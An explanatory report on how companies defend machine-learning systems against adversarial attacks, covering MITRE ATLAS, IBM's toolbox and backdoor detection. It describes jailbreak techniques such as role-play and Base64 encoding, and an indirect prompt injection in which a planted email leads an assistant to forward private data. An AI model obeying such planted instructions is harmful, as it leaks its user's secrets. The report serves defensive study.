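# How large technology companies defend machine learning against adversarial attacks, and how their work becomes shared tools and standards

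## Attacks on machine-learning systems and how a defence is measured

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine-learning systems and of defences against them. A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A spam filter learns from mail that people have marked as spam, an image classifier from labelled photographs, and a chatbot from an enormous body of text. This lets attackers do things they can't do to ordinary software, such as presenting an input unlike anything in the examples or tampering with the examples themselves. Researchers fooled simple spam filters in 2004, and by 2013 two groups had independently found an effective general method for fooling neural networks, the kind of model behind most of today's AI. Microsoft, NVIDIA, IBM, Google and Meta all build or sell machine-learning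 systems and have published work on protecting them.

### The kinds of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US standards agency NIST, sorts attacks partly by whether they happen while the model is learning or while people are using it.

In evasion, which belongs to the later stage, the attacker alters an input, often only slightly, so that a trained model gets it wrong. The altered input is called an adversarial example. In one well-known demonstration, researchers put black and white stickers on road signs and a classifier misread them. Another team printed eyeglass frames that made a face-recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else. Criminals use cruder methods. The identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, including some with masks, deepfakes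 and pictures of other people.

Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with the training data or the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) so that the model misbehaves later. Systems that keep learning from the public are especially exposed. In 2016, users poisoned Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay, and the company withdrew it in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Google's Gmail spam filter. Poisoning can also create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In BadNets, the first such attack (2017), researchers put a small patch on some of the training images and relabelled those images as a class of their choice. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. A test on ordinary images would not reveal the backdoor, because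 they do not contain the patch.

In model extraction, the attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to recover its parameters or build a close copy. Researchers have done this to several online prediction services. Privacy attacks target the training data. Membership inference, for example, determines whether a particular record was in that data. If the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, knowing that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

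Language models made it possible to attack a system in ordinary language. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its developer's rules, for instance by asking it to play a character who has none, or by writing the request in an encoding such as Base64, which the model can decode but its safety training may not have covered. In a direct prompt injection, the user types instructions that override those of the application's developer, perhaps to make the application reveal the developer's hidden instructions. Usage varies, and *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind report on the company's own models, counts jailbreaks as one type of direct prompt injection.

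In an indirect prompt injection, the victim is usually the user and the attacker is a third party outside the conversation. Shi and colleagues give the example of someone who regularly asks an assistant to summarise unread mail. The attacker sends that person an email containing an instruction to forward their private messages. When the assistant fetches the mail, the model may carry out the instruction, because instructions and data reach it in the same prompt and current models do not perfectly separate them. The damage depends on what the assistant can do. A model that only writes text can mislead its user, but an agent, a system in which a language model calls tools such as email or a browser, can send the messages.

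### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

A claim that a defence works means little without a threat model, which is a statement of whom it works against. In Shi and colleagues' threat model for the email case, the attacker wants to extract private information, such as a passport number, from the conversation or the retrieved data. The attacker cannot change what the user types but can plant text in material that the assistant may fetch. The attacker may know roughly what the user tends to ask but does not know the passport number in advance, so the planted text has to work regardless of the number or what the user said before.

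The other major variable is the attacker's access to the model. An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the model, including its architecture and parameters. One with black-box access can only send inputs and look at outputs. Grey-box access falls in between, for example when the attacker can also see the probabilities the model gave to its possible answers. Most outsiders have black-box access to a company's private model, while anyone who downloads a model with published weights has white-box access to it.

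Keeping a model private gives it only limited protection. An adversarial example made for one model often fools another, so an attacker can train a substitute model, use full access to it to develop an attack, and then use that attack against the private model. Model extraction is often a step towards such an attack. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods for evading a classifier typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

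### Evasion and adversarial training as formulas

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attack and the defence into one expression. The attacker's half is:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\; x+\delta,\; y)$$

Here $x$ is the input, such as a photograph, $y$ is its correct label, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that maximizes the loss without changing any pixel by more than $\varepsilon$. On a scale of 256 brightness levels, an $\varepsilon$ of 8 allows a change that most people would overlook.

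The standard way to search for $\delta$ is projected gradient descent. The attacker computes the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the loss, and changes every pixel slightly in that direction. The attacker then reduces any total change larger than $\varepsilon$ to that limit, and repeats the process. Mądry and colleagues ran this search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They concluded that an attacker who relies on gradients would probably not do much better, though they allowed that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

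Adversarial training wraps a minimisation around the attacker's maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\; x+\delta,\; y)\right]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the data. In practice, the trainer takes a batch of examples, alters each one to attack the current model, keeps the correct labels, and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered batch. This changes the model, so the trainer must attack it again for the next batch.

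If the loss ends up small for every permitted change, then no permitted attack can succeed. This guarantee has two limits. Training only approximates the inner maximum, and the guarantee covers only the permitted changes. A sticker on a road sign, for example, alters a few pixels by far more than a limit of 8 levels per pixel allows, but it can still appear on the street. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues reached 89% accuracy under their strongest attacks on a standard set of handwritten digits, and 46% on a standard set of small photographs. Those figures are now out of date, but researchers still use the formula to frame the problem.

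This formulation fits text less neatly, since an attacker who writes an email is not limited by an $\varepsilon$. Shi and colleagues keep the maximisation, but their attacker searches for the one planted text that succeeds most often across many sample conversations, each with a different secret. They also use "adversarial training" in a looser sense, to mean any training on adversarial data. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, insist on the older, narrower sense. They argue that training on a fixed set of attacks gives little protection against new ones, and that meaningful robustness has come only from searching for attacks inside the training loop, and then only against the type of attack used there.

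### Counting successes

The usual measure of a defence is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. It is fairly simple to apply in the email case. Shi and colleagues build conversations with fictional secrets, develop the planted text on some of them, and report its success rate on others not used to develop it. An attempt counts only if the model calls the function that sends mail, with the attacker's address as recipient and the secret in the message. They also report how many queries the attacker used to find the text.

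That last number matters because attackers can try again. Suppose each attempt succeeds 1 time in 100 and the attempts are independent. All of them fail with probability $0.99^K$ after $K$ attempts, so at least one succeeds with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{K}$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 300 attempts all fail is $0.99^{300}$, or about 0.05, so the attacker gets through about 95% of the time. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) uses the same calculation to give success rates of roughly 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 400. A vendor could truthfully advertise a 1% attack success rate for this defence even though a patient attacker would probably break it.

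Real attempts rarely all have the same chance of success. If half of all harmful requests succeed 2 times in 100 and the other half never do, the average attempt still succeeds 1 time in 100, but after 300 attempts at each request only about half have got through. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) analyses the general case, using data that include repeated jailbreak attempts. For any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over many problems, it can fall much more slowly, as a power law, because some problems have a tiny chance of success on each attempt. The 95% figure is therefore right for one request with a known, fixed chance of success, but may be too high for a mixed collection. It may be too low if the attacker learns from each failure.

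Researchers also count successful attacks differently. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for detecting injected instructions in web pages, counts an attack as successful if at least one attempt reaches the goal, and reports first-attempt success separately. *The Great Pretender* (2026) measures whether a jailbreak prompt keeps working when repeated, which can sharply lower the success rate. A prompt that works half the time succeeds in ten trials out of ten only about once in a thousand. The first method suits a defender who must prevent every leak, and the second suits a researcher who wants to know whether an attack is reliable, but the resulting rates are not comparable.

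A person, or more often another model, must also decide what counts as a successful attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) disputes an earlier study's jailbreak success rate of over 80% for "political activities" on two OpenAI models, arguing that the prompts in that category did not properly represent what the company's rules forbid. Answering a harmless question is not a jailbreak. The judge's errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. By the arithmetic above, a judge that wrongly marks 1 harmless response in 100 as a success will report at least one success in 300 attempts about 95% of the time, even if the defence never failed.

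### What a defence costs

The second measurement is the loss of ordinary performance, since a defence that blocked every input would cut the attacks' success rate to zero but be useless. For a classifier, this is measured by accuracy on unaltered inputs. Adversarial training usually lowers that accuracy, and it also requires more computation because it repeatedly searches for attacks. For a filter, the measure is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly blocks. Even a low rate adds up, since a mail filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages will flag 100 in every 10,000, and users may well switch it off. For an agent, the measure is the share of legitimate tasks that it can still complete.

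Researchers disagree about how much a defence must reduce a model's performance. Vassilev and colleagues describe an inherent trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Shi and colleagues report from their experience with Gemini that, with a concerted effort, developers can train a model on attacks without noticeably harming its other abilities. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the first is based largely on classifiers, while the second concerns one language model and one family of attacks, as measured by the company that makes the model. Either way, an attack success rate is incomplete without a figure for the model's performance.

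### Why the tester must know the defence

The most common way to test a defence is to run a published list of attacks against it and report how many succeed. This static test is also the one that makes the defence look strongest, and it can only show that the defence stops attacks designed without knowledge of it. An adaptive attack is designed against the particular defence being tested. Nasr and colleagues trace the principle of testing against such attacks to cryptography, where designers have assumed since Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883 that the enemy knows the system.

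Several defences for image classifiers did well in tests because they made the model's gradients useless, which misled attackers who followed them. The adversarial examples still existed, and attackers who understood the defence found them by using an approximate gradient instead. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and Florian Tramèr and colleagues later got past thirteen more defences. Defences for language models have failed in a similar way. Nasr and colleagues bypassed twelve recent ones, most of them with attack success rates above 90%, where the original tests had mostly reported rates near zero.

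Real attackers may rarely go to such lengths. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers examined 4,600 images that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, made only by cropping, masking or blurring the images. A defence that stops only simple attacks has some value against attackers like these. But its measured success rate doesn't show how well it would work against someone with a reason to try harder, and many people have that reason when the defence protects a widely used product.

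Even a good adaptive test can only show that a defence is broken. If the testers fail to break it, they may just have run out of time or ideas. How strongly their failure supports the defence therefore depends on who they were, how much effort they spent, and whether they had access to the design and code.

### Why companies do this work

Large technology companies defend machine learning most obviously because their own products are targets. These have included Microsoft's Tay and Google's Gmail filter, and Google's Gemini can now read its users' mail. Companies that rent out models through their cloud services also need to assure clients that a stranger cannot copy the model, read the training data or take over an application the client has built on it. A public failure also damages a company's reputation, as Tay damaged Microsoft's.

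The companies publish research papers, some with code. They also release software that lets organisations attack their own systems before others do, such as Microsoft's PyRIT and NVIDIA's garak, and software that inspects or blocks a model's inputs and outputs while it runs. They have helped write catalogues of known attacks, so that security teams can describe incidents in the same terms. They have also helped write specifications, which define a format or procedure precisely enough for competitors to build products that work together. For example, a specification can define how to sign a model file so that its recipient can check that nobody has altered it.

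## Microsoft's interviews with 28 organisations and the attack catalogue made with MITRE

For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations on behalf of Microsoft to find out how they were coping with attacks on machine learning. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, sometimes the same person. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and most worked in cybersecurity, healthcare, government, consulting or banking. Only two built their machine-learning systems from scratch. The others used free toolkits or rented models from cloud providers.

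The interviewers chose organisations that had already invested seriously in machine learning. They acknowledged that the sample included no startups, came mostly from the United States and Europe, and leaned towards security-sensitive fields. If anything, these organisations should have been better prepared than average.

### What the organisations answered

All 28 organisations said the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only 5 had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Only 6, all either large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst named spear-phishing and malware as the main threats and said attacks on models looked "futuristic". Because large companies had released toolkits such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, many analysts assumed these toolkits already resisted manipulation.

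The paper gives two versions of its most quoted figure. In the introduction, Siva Kumar and colleagues write that 25 of the 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their systems. In the findings, they report 22 of 25, leaving out three government bodies that did not answer satisfactorily. Adding those three to the 22 would give the 25 in the introduction, though the paper doesn't explain the difference. Both shares are close to nine in ten, but only 22 of all 28 organisations, or 79%, explicitly said they lacked the tools.

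The interviewers also asked which single attack would hurt the organisation most. Poisoning came first with 10 answers, followed by model stealing with 6. Model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model's answers) and backdoors got 4 each, membership inference 3, and adversarial examples 2. Nobody chose adversarial examples in the physical world, such as stickers on road signs, perhaps because none of these organisations made cars or drones. Siva Kumar and colleagues suspect that organisations feared poisoning because they remembered Tay. Each of the 28 organisations had one choice, but the answers add up to 29, as does the breakdown by sector, so the interviewers may have counted one organisation twice.

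### The gaps in ordinary security practice

Siva Kumar and colleagues compared these answers with the Security Development Lifecycle, a routine of checks that Microsoft developed after the Code Red worm exploited a one-line error in its web server in 2001. They listed twelve places where the routine had no adequate counterpart for machine learning:

| Stage | What was missing |
|---|---|
| Development | a curated repository of attacks; secure coding guidance; tools that analyse code and test models; logging; shareable detection rules |
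| Before release | automatic security tests in the build process; red teams for models; centres where outsiders can inspect a system |
| During an attack | numbers and severity scores for weaknesses; response plans; forensics; ways to patch a model |

Some gaps were narrower than others. For example, open-source libraries for testing models against adversarial examples already existed. The paper also credited Facebook with the first AI red team and described the practice as unexplored elsewhere, but Microsoft has since said it formed its own AI red team in 2018.

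The most concrete request was for a repository of attacks. Security teams already had ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods run by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. Each ATT&CK entry describes a method, names the groups known to use it and suggests ways to detect it. Siva Kumar and colleagues wanted researchers who published a new attack on machine learning to register it there, so that analysts could find it alongside conventional cyberattacks.

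They also wanted a way to number and score weaknesses in models. A flaw in ordinary software gets an identifier in a public list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), and a severity score out of 10. One flaw in Internet Explorer, for example, was CVE-2020-0674, with a score of 7.5. This gives companies a shared name for the flaw and a rough idea of its urgency. Siva Kumar and colleagues did not know how to score a weakness in a model, or how to check that a patched model worked as well as the old one and was no longer open to the same attack.

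### From the Threat Matrix to ATLAS

Microsoft released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix in October 2020 with MITRE and a group of industrial and academic partners. Microsoft also published Counterfit, a tool for automating attacks on models. In June 2021 MITRE launched the matrix's successor, ATLAS, as a public website. According to MITRE's release note (2021), ATLAS began with 16 tactics, 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies, and MITRE took 14 of the tactics directly from ATT&CK. ATLAS was a separate catalogue, but security analysts could read it the way they already read ATT&CK.

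A tactic is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as Reconnaissance (gathering information) or Exfiltration (getting stolen data out). Two of the current tactics have no counterpart in ATT&CK. AI Model Access covers ways of reaching the model, from using a public product to obtaining its internals, and AI Attack Staging covers preparations such as training a substitute model or poisoning the target.

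A technique is a way of achieving a tactic. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file behind the website, gives each technique an identifier, a description, a list of the kinds of system it applies to and, where one exists, a link to the equivalent in ATT&CK. One technique under Reconnaissance, for example, is searching technical publications, with sub-techniques for conference papers, preprints and company blogs. According to the entry on conference papers, company laboratories often publish enough detail for an adversary to implement the work, which is a problem for companies that publish their defences.

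Since September 2025, each technique has also had a maturity grade, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). A technique is Feasible if it has worked in research, Demonstrated if it has worked in an exercise against a realistic system, and Realized if attackers have used it in a real incident.

A mitigation describes an action a defender can take and the stages of a system's life at which to take it. One mitigation relevant to the email attack described earlier is to restrict an agent's use of tools once untrusted data has entered its prompt. The assistant could still summarise a stranger's message, but would then have to ask the user before sending anything. A case study lists, in order, the techniques an attacker used and the tactic each one served.

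### One case study, step by step

In 2019 Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Australian firm Skylight Cyber got malicious files past a BlackBerry Cylance antivirus product that relied on machine learning. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers trick AI-based antivirus into accepting malicious files* reported that they did not have to alter the malware's code. They found a string that made the product accept a malicious file when they added it to the end of the file. MITRE added the case to the Threat Matrix, and it is now in ATLAS.

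PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection*, a copy of the ATLAS record, divides the attack into six steps, each with a different technique. Under Reconnaissance, the researchers read what Cylance had made public about its detector. Under AI Model Access, they used the product, as any customer could. Under Discovery, they studied the information it gave about how it scored files. In the remaining steps, they worked out which features the model relied on, built the string from them, and evaded the scanner. A company with a similar product can look up each technique and MITRE's mitigations for it. It could, for instance, stop showing customers detailed scores.

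Cylance made three changes in response, according to a note by CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software flaws. The company added anti-tampering controls to the software that reads files, trained the model to detect when some features carried disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. CERT/CC judged that these changes should block the specific string and make similar ones harder to find, but it expected no easy solution because the flaw was an instance of a general weakness in machine learning.

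The case also shows how little has come of the request for numbers and scores. CERT/CC has a note on it, ATLAS has a case study, and AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, gave it the identifier AVID-2023-V004. PromptRiskDB's copy of the record links to no CVE entry. AVID classes its own entry as an "ATLAS Case Study", so its numbering here depends on the ATLAS catalogue. Users of ordinary software can use a CVE number to check whether they have a known weakness, but neither identifier is much help to a company that wants to know whether its own, different model has the same weakness.

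### How the catalogue has grown

The catalogue has more than tripled since 2021. The 2021 and 2025 figures below are from MITRE. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, gave the 2026 figures in August 2026, citing MITRE.

| | June 2021 | September 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Techniques and sub-techniques | 47 | 112 | 170 |
| Case studies | 13 | 33 | 57 |
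| Mitigations | not given | 26 | 35 |

EC-Council calls all 170 "techniques", but that figure almost certainly includes sub-techniques, because a May data export from MITRE (2026) listed 101 techniques.

Much of the catalogue's recent growth concerns language models and agents. Microsoft worked with MITRE on an earlier update for generative AI, and ExecutiveBiz reported that it included a privacy leak through a ChatGPT plugin. In September 2025 MITRE added techniques for attacking agents that it had developed with Zenity, which sells security for agents and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Late in 2025 MITRE added mitigations covering an agent's permissions, human approval of its actions, and protection of its stored memory. Zenity (2026) also contributed a technique in which attackers exploit an AI service's programming interface, and a case study of SesameOp, malware that received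 its commands through such an interface.

A wider group of companies contributes through a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense began in 2024. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) credit the project with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. They thank sixteen organisations, including the bank JPMorganChase, the hospital company HCA Healthcare, the security vendor CrowdStrike, and Siemens. Microsoft is the only one of this report's five companies among them. The project also made it easier for outsiders to submit entries, and MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly. Researchers now have a working place to register their attacks, six years after Siva Kumar and colleagues asked them to do so.

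### What later surveys found

It is harder to tell whether practitioners know more than they did in 2020. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) collected anonymous questionnaires from 139 people who worked with machine learning in at least 26 countries. Of these, 28.7% reported knowledge of adversarial machine learning, compared with 5 of 28 organisations (18%) in the Microsoft interviews. The two figures measure different things, because the questionnaire counted individuals who rated their own knowledge. Grosse and colleagues also recruited partly through online communities that included users of IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences, and some of the people they approached declined because they felt they did not know enough. The recruitment method and these refusals would both raise the 28.7% figure.

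The survey is more informative about how often attacks happened. Of its 139 respondents, 17.3% had seen someone circumvent an AI system, but when Grosse and colleagues read the descriptions, only five (3.6%) described an attack on machine learning itself. Three of these were evasion and two were poisoning. The two respondents who reported evasion of self-driving vehicles doubted that it was deliberate. In the clearest case of poisoning, a partner's employees who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work.

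Asked for their most pressing AI security challenges before the questionnaire mentioned any particular attack, respondents named ordinary security problems such as access control 35 times and adversarial machine learning 21 times. This ranking was reasonable given how few attacks they had seen, and it was much the same as the analyst's in 2020.

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent of the three studies, but its industry part had only 12 respondents, some of whom the researchers recruited at a conference in 2023. Five of the 12 had found security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects. Concern about attacks had a statistically significant association with a background in security but not with one in machine learning. This contrast is fragile in such a small sample, since one of the two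 results for machine learning ($p = 0.056$) only just missed the usual threshold for significance.

Poisoning has consistently ranked first. It was the most common choice in 2020, and Grosse and colleagues' respondents mentioned it 7 times unprompted, compared with 3 times for evasion and once for model stealing. Five of the eight people Kakkad and colleagues asked about neural networks thought poisoning was the most likely attack. None of these rankings includes prompt injection, so they are of little use for judging how well practitioners understand the attacks on agents that MITRE has been adding.

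### What a catalogue can do for defenders

ATLAS mainly gives people who build models and people who secure networks the same words for the same attacks. In *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), the software consultancy Thoughtworks recommends it for threat modelling, arguing that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook risks. However, it rates ATLAS "Assess", its label for things worth exploring but not yet ready for a trial recommendation. Grosse and colleagues found that people with prior knowledge of adversarial machine learning were more concerned about individual attacks. This gives some indirect support for spreading the vocabulary, although people who were already worried may simply have read more about the attacks.

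Organisations can also use a catalogue to rehearse attacks. Cunningham and Dotter describe playbooks for imitating an attack, starting with prompt injection against a company chatbot, and plans to add them to MITRE's software for simulating attackers. Detection is less developed. Siva Kumar and colleagues wanted detection rules that analysts could share. The October 2026 edition of ATT&CK has 703 detection strategies for company networks alone, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), but the published counts for ATLAS include no comparable category.

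The size of the catalogue is a poor guide to the danger. Cylance's case is labelled an exercise, not a crime, and a technique can be added because one laboratory made it work. The maturity grades let defenders start with the attacks that criminals have already used, but a technique graded Realized may have been used only once. The catalogue gained 45 techniques in two years, but attackers did not necessarily invent 45 new methods in that time, because sixteen organisations were also looking for techniques to add.

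The largest omission is any measure of how well the defences work. MITRE grades the maturity of attacks but not of mitigations. In its entry on guardrails, it recommends filters for prompts, retrieved documents and tool calls, and refers readers to documentation for NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety. It gives no attack success rate, false-positive rate or threat model for either product. An organisation could install a filter for every relevant entry in ATLAS and still not know how many attacks would get through. MITRE does advise users to keep testing guardrails and attacking them with red teams. This is sound advice given how easily Nasr and colleagues got past published defences.

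## IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and the DARPA programme that extended it

In April 2018 IBM published the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a free Python library with code for attacks and defences, which organisations can use to test their own systems. At first it dealt mainly with image classifiers. By version 1.4, announced in 2020 in IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, it covered evasion, poisoning, model extraction and attacks on the privacy of training data. That summer IBM gave the library to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that hosts open-source projects. DARPA, the US military's research agency, helped pay for its development.

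### One wrapper for each kind of model

Attack code written for one machine learning framework, such as TensorFlow, PyTorch or scikit-learn, does not run on a model built with another. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes how ART solves this problem with a wrapper, a layer of code that provides the same few commands for every framework. The `predict` command returns the model's probability for each class, and `fit` trains the model on the examples it receives. The wrapper also stores the permitted range of input values, so that an attack doesn't produce a pixel brighter than white.

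Wrappers for neural networks can also return the gradient of the loss and the activations, which are the numbers that the network's units produce while it processes an input. Projected gradient descent needs that gradient, so it cannot run on a decision tree, which has none. ART therefore has a separate attack for decision trees, and others that use only a model's answers. For a model that the tester can only query, ART has a wrapper for any Python function that returns predictions. A tester can run each attack on any model that provides the information the attack needs.

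Users can also attach some defences to the wrapper as a list, which it applies in order. One such defence is JPEG compression, which discards fine detail in an image before the model receives it.

### One session, from first attack to second measurement

Suppose a team has trained a network to read handwritten digits and wants to know how well it resists evasion. With ART, the work goes like this:

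1. The team wraps the network and states the range of its pixel values.
2. It calls `predict` on test images that the network has not seen before and counts the correct answers. This gives the ordinary accuracy.
3. It chooses an attack, such as projected gradient descent, and sets the limit $\varepsilon$ on the change to each pixel. The attack returns an altered copy of every test image.
4. It calls `predict` on the altered copies and counts again. An undefended network usually gets most of them wrong.
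5. It retrains the network with the library's adversarial trainer.
6. It attacks the retrained network and repeats both counts.

The last step needs a new set of altered images, because the first set came from the old network's gradients.

If the team has invented its own defence, a session like this is only a static test, because the library's attacks were written before the defence existed. IBM Research's *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0* (2018) lists accounting for attackers who know about a defence as a key next step for the library. The common commands make an adaptive attack easier to write, but somebody still has to study the defence and write one.

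### Activation clustering, a defence against backdoors

Version 0.3.0 of the toolbox, which IBM announced at the Black Hat security conference in August 2018, added a way to find poisoned training data. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) explain the method in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. They assume an attacker who can add mislabelled examples to the training data but cannot change the training process or the finished model. In one test, the attacker adds pictures of stop signs with a sticky note on them, labelled as speed limits.

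The trained network gives the same answer for a real speed-limit sign and for a stop sign with a note, but for different reasons. It recognises the first by the features of a speed-limit sign, and the second by the features of a stop sign plus the note. Chen and colleagues expected this difference to appear in the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the network's output. Their method has four steps:

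1. Train the network on the untrusted data, poison included.
2. Run all the training examples through it, record the last hidden layer's activations, and group them by class.
3. Compress each example's activations to about ten numbers, because distances between points become less informative when every point has thousands of coordinates.
4. Within each class, split the examples into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that puts each point with the nearest of two centres and then moves the centres until they settle.

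K-means always produces two clusters, even when the class is clean, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues tried three tests. The simplest looks at size, since a small cluster beside a large one is suspicious. The second uses the silhouette score, which measures how cleanly the two clusters separate. The third, exclusionary reclassification, removes a cluster, trains a new network without it, and asks that network to classify the removed examples. If $l$ of them get the label they came with and $p$ get the most common other label, the defender treats the cluster as poison when

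$$\frac{l}{p} < 1$$

The new network was not trained on examples of the trick, so it tends to classify the stop signs with notes as stop signs, and $l$ is small.

The third test, exclusionary reclassification, worked best, though it requires training another network. Across ten classes, the ratio never rose above 0.13 for a poisoned cluster and never fell below 3.5 for a clean one. In the other two tests, results for clean and poisoned classes overlapped. A clean class of digits split 70 to 30, almost the same as a class of warning signs in which 30% of the examples were poisoned. Two poisoned classes had silhouette scores of 0.09 and 0.10, while some clean classes reached 0.11.

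When 10% of each class of handwritten digits was poisoned, clustering the network's activations separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw images. It made no mistakes on traffic signs, or on film reviews in which the trigger was the signature "travelerthehorse". It also worked when Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one varied class. To repair a network, they gave the poisoned examples their correct labels and continued training. This took 14 passes through those examples, compared with 80 passes through the full data to retrain from scratch.

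Chen and colleagues chose the triggers for all of these tests, and poisoned examples always made up roughly a tenth or more of the class. They argued that an attacker who did not know how the defender would train the network would struggle to make poisoned examples activate it like clean ones. They did not test such an attack, though, and said that further work was warranted.

Later work found weaknesses in this approach. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that a related method, which also clusters internal features, separates the data poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested activation clustering on backdoors in networks that nobody had poisoned. The scores of clean sets and sets containing triggers overlapped, and many clean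 sets looked more suspicious than those with triggers. This test was harsher than the method's threat model, because there was no poisoned training data to find. It also relied on the silhouette score, one of the two tests that Chen and colleagues had already found less reliable. Microsoft's later backdoor scanner starts from the finished model instead of the training data.

### GARD and the Armory testbed

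DARPA (2019) announced the Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme because existing defences protected only against specific attacks chosen in advance. DARPA wanted a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences that work against broad categories of attack, and better ways to test them. GARD's manager, Bruce Draper, said in an interview for the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 6* that it had about 15 partners. Universities developed most of the algorithms, while companies did most of the testing work. Intel, for example, led a four-year project with Georgia Tech on object detection, according to I-Connect007's *Intel Joins GA Tech in Darpa Program to Mitigate Machine Learning Attacks*.

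IBM, Two Six Technologies, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research built the part of DARPA's GARD programme that outsiders could use. In December 2021, DARPA released four resources (DARPA, 2021). One was an extended version of ART, which Draper described as the toolset for developers. Another was Armory, a testbed for people who evaluate systems built by others.

To run an evaluation, Armory reads a configuration file, fetches the model and data, and runs the whole test in a container, a sealed package that behaves the same way on a laptop and on a rented server. Another laboratory can run the same file to check the result. Every attack and defence in Armory follows ART's templates, so an evaluator can replace one attack with another without changing anything else.

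The third resource, a dataset called APRICOT, deals with adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that make an object detector miss or misidentify objects. DARPA's Matt Turek gave the example of a sticker that makes a classifier mistake a tank for a school bus. The fourth, from Google Research, is a set of "test dummies", defences already known to be broken that each represent a common idea. Newcomers practise by finding the flaw in each one.

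According to DARPA, researchers often believed that a defence would work against a range of attacks, then found that it failed against minor variations. Budget documents quoted in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) call existing techniques "brittle" and attribute this to weak testing and a focus on individual attacks. In the same article, Turek says that GARD built state-of-the-art defences, but he gives no attack success rate for them, and neither do DARPA's 2021 release and its programme page. Draper did not expect any defence to last forever, but he hoped that if everyone used ART's interfaces, a new defence could spread quickly after each new attack.

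The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024, when the programme was due to end. DARPA passed some of GARD's tools to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the use of AI across the US defence department.

### How the library became a foundation's project

IBM donated ART to the Linux Foundation's AI arm, now LF AI & Data, saying it wanted AI and security specialists to build the tools together. LF AI & Data admits young projects to an "incubation" stage and later lets them graduate. The foundation says ART entered incubation in June 2020.

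Under LF AI & Data's draft rules of November 2020, a project needed code from at least five organisations, 1,000 stars (public bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub, and a badge for sound software practice to graduate. A later version of the rules specifies a gold badge and requires a collaboration with another of the foundation's projects. The foundation's technical committee must also vote in favour. The criteria do not cover whether a library's defences stop attacks.

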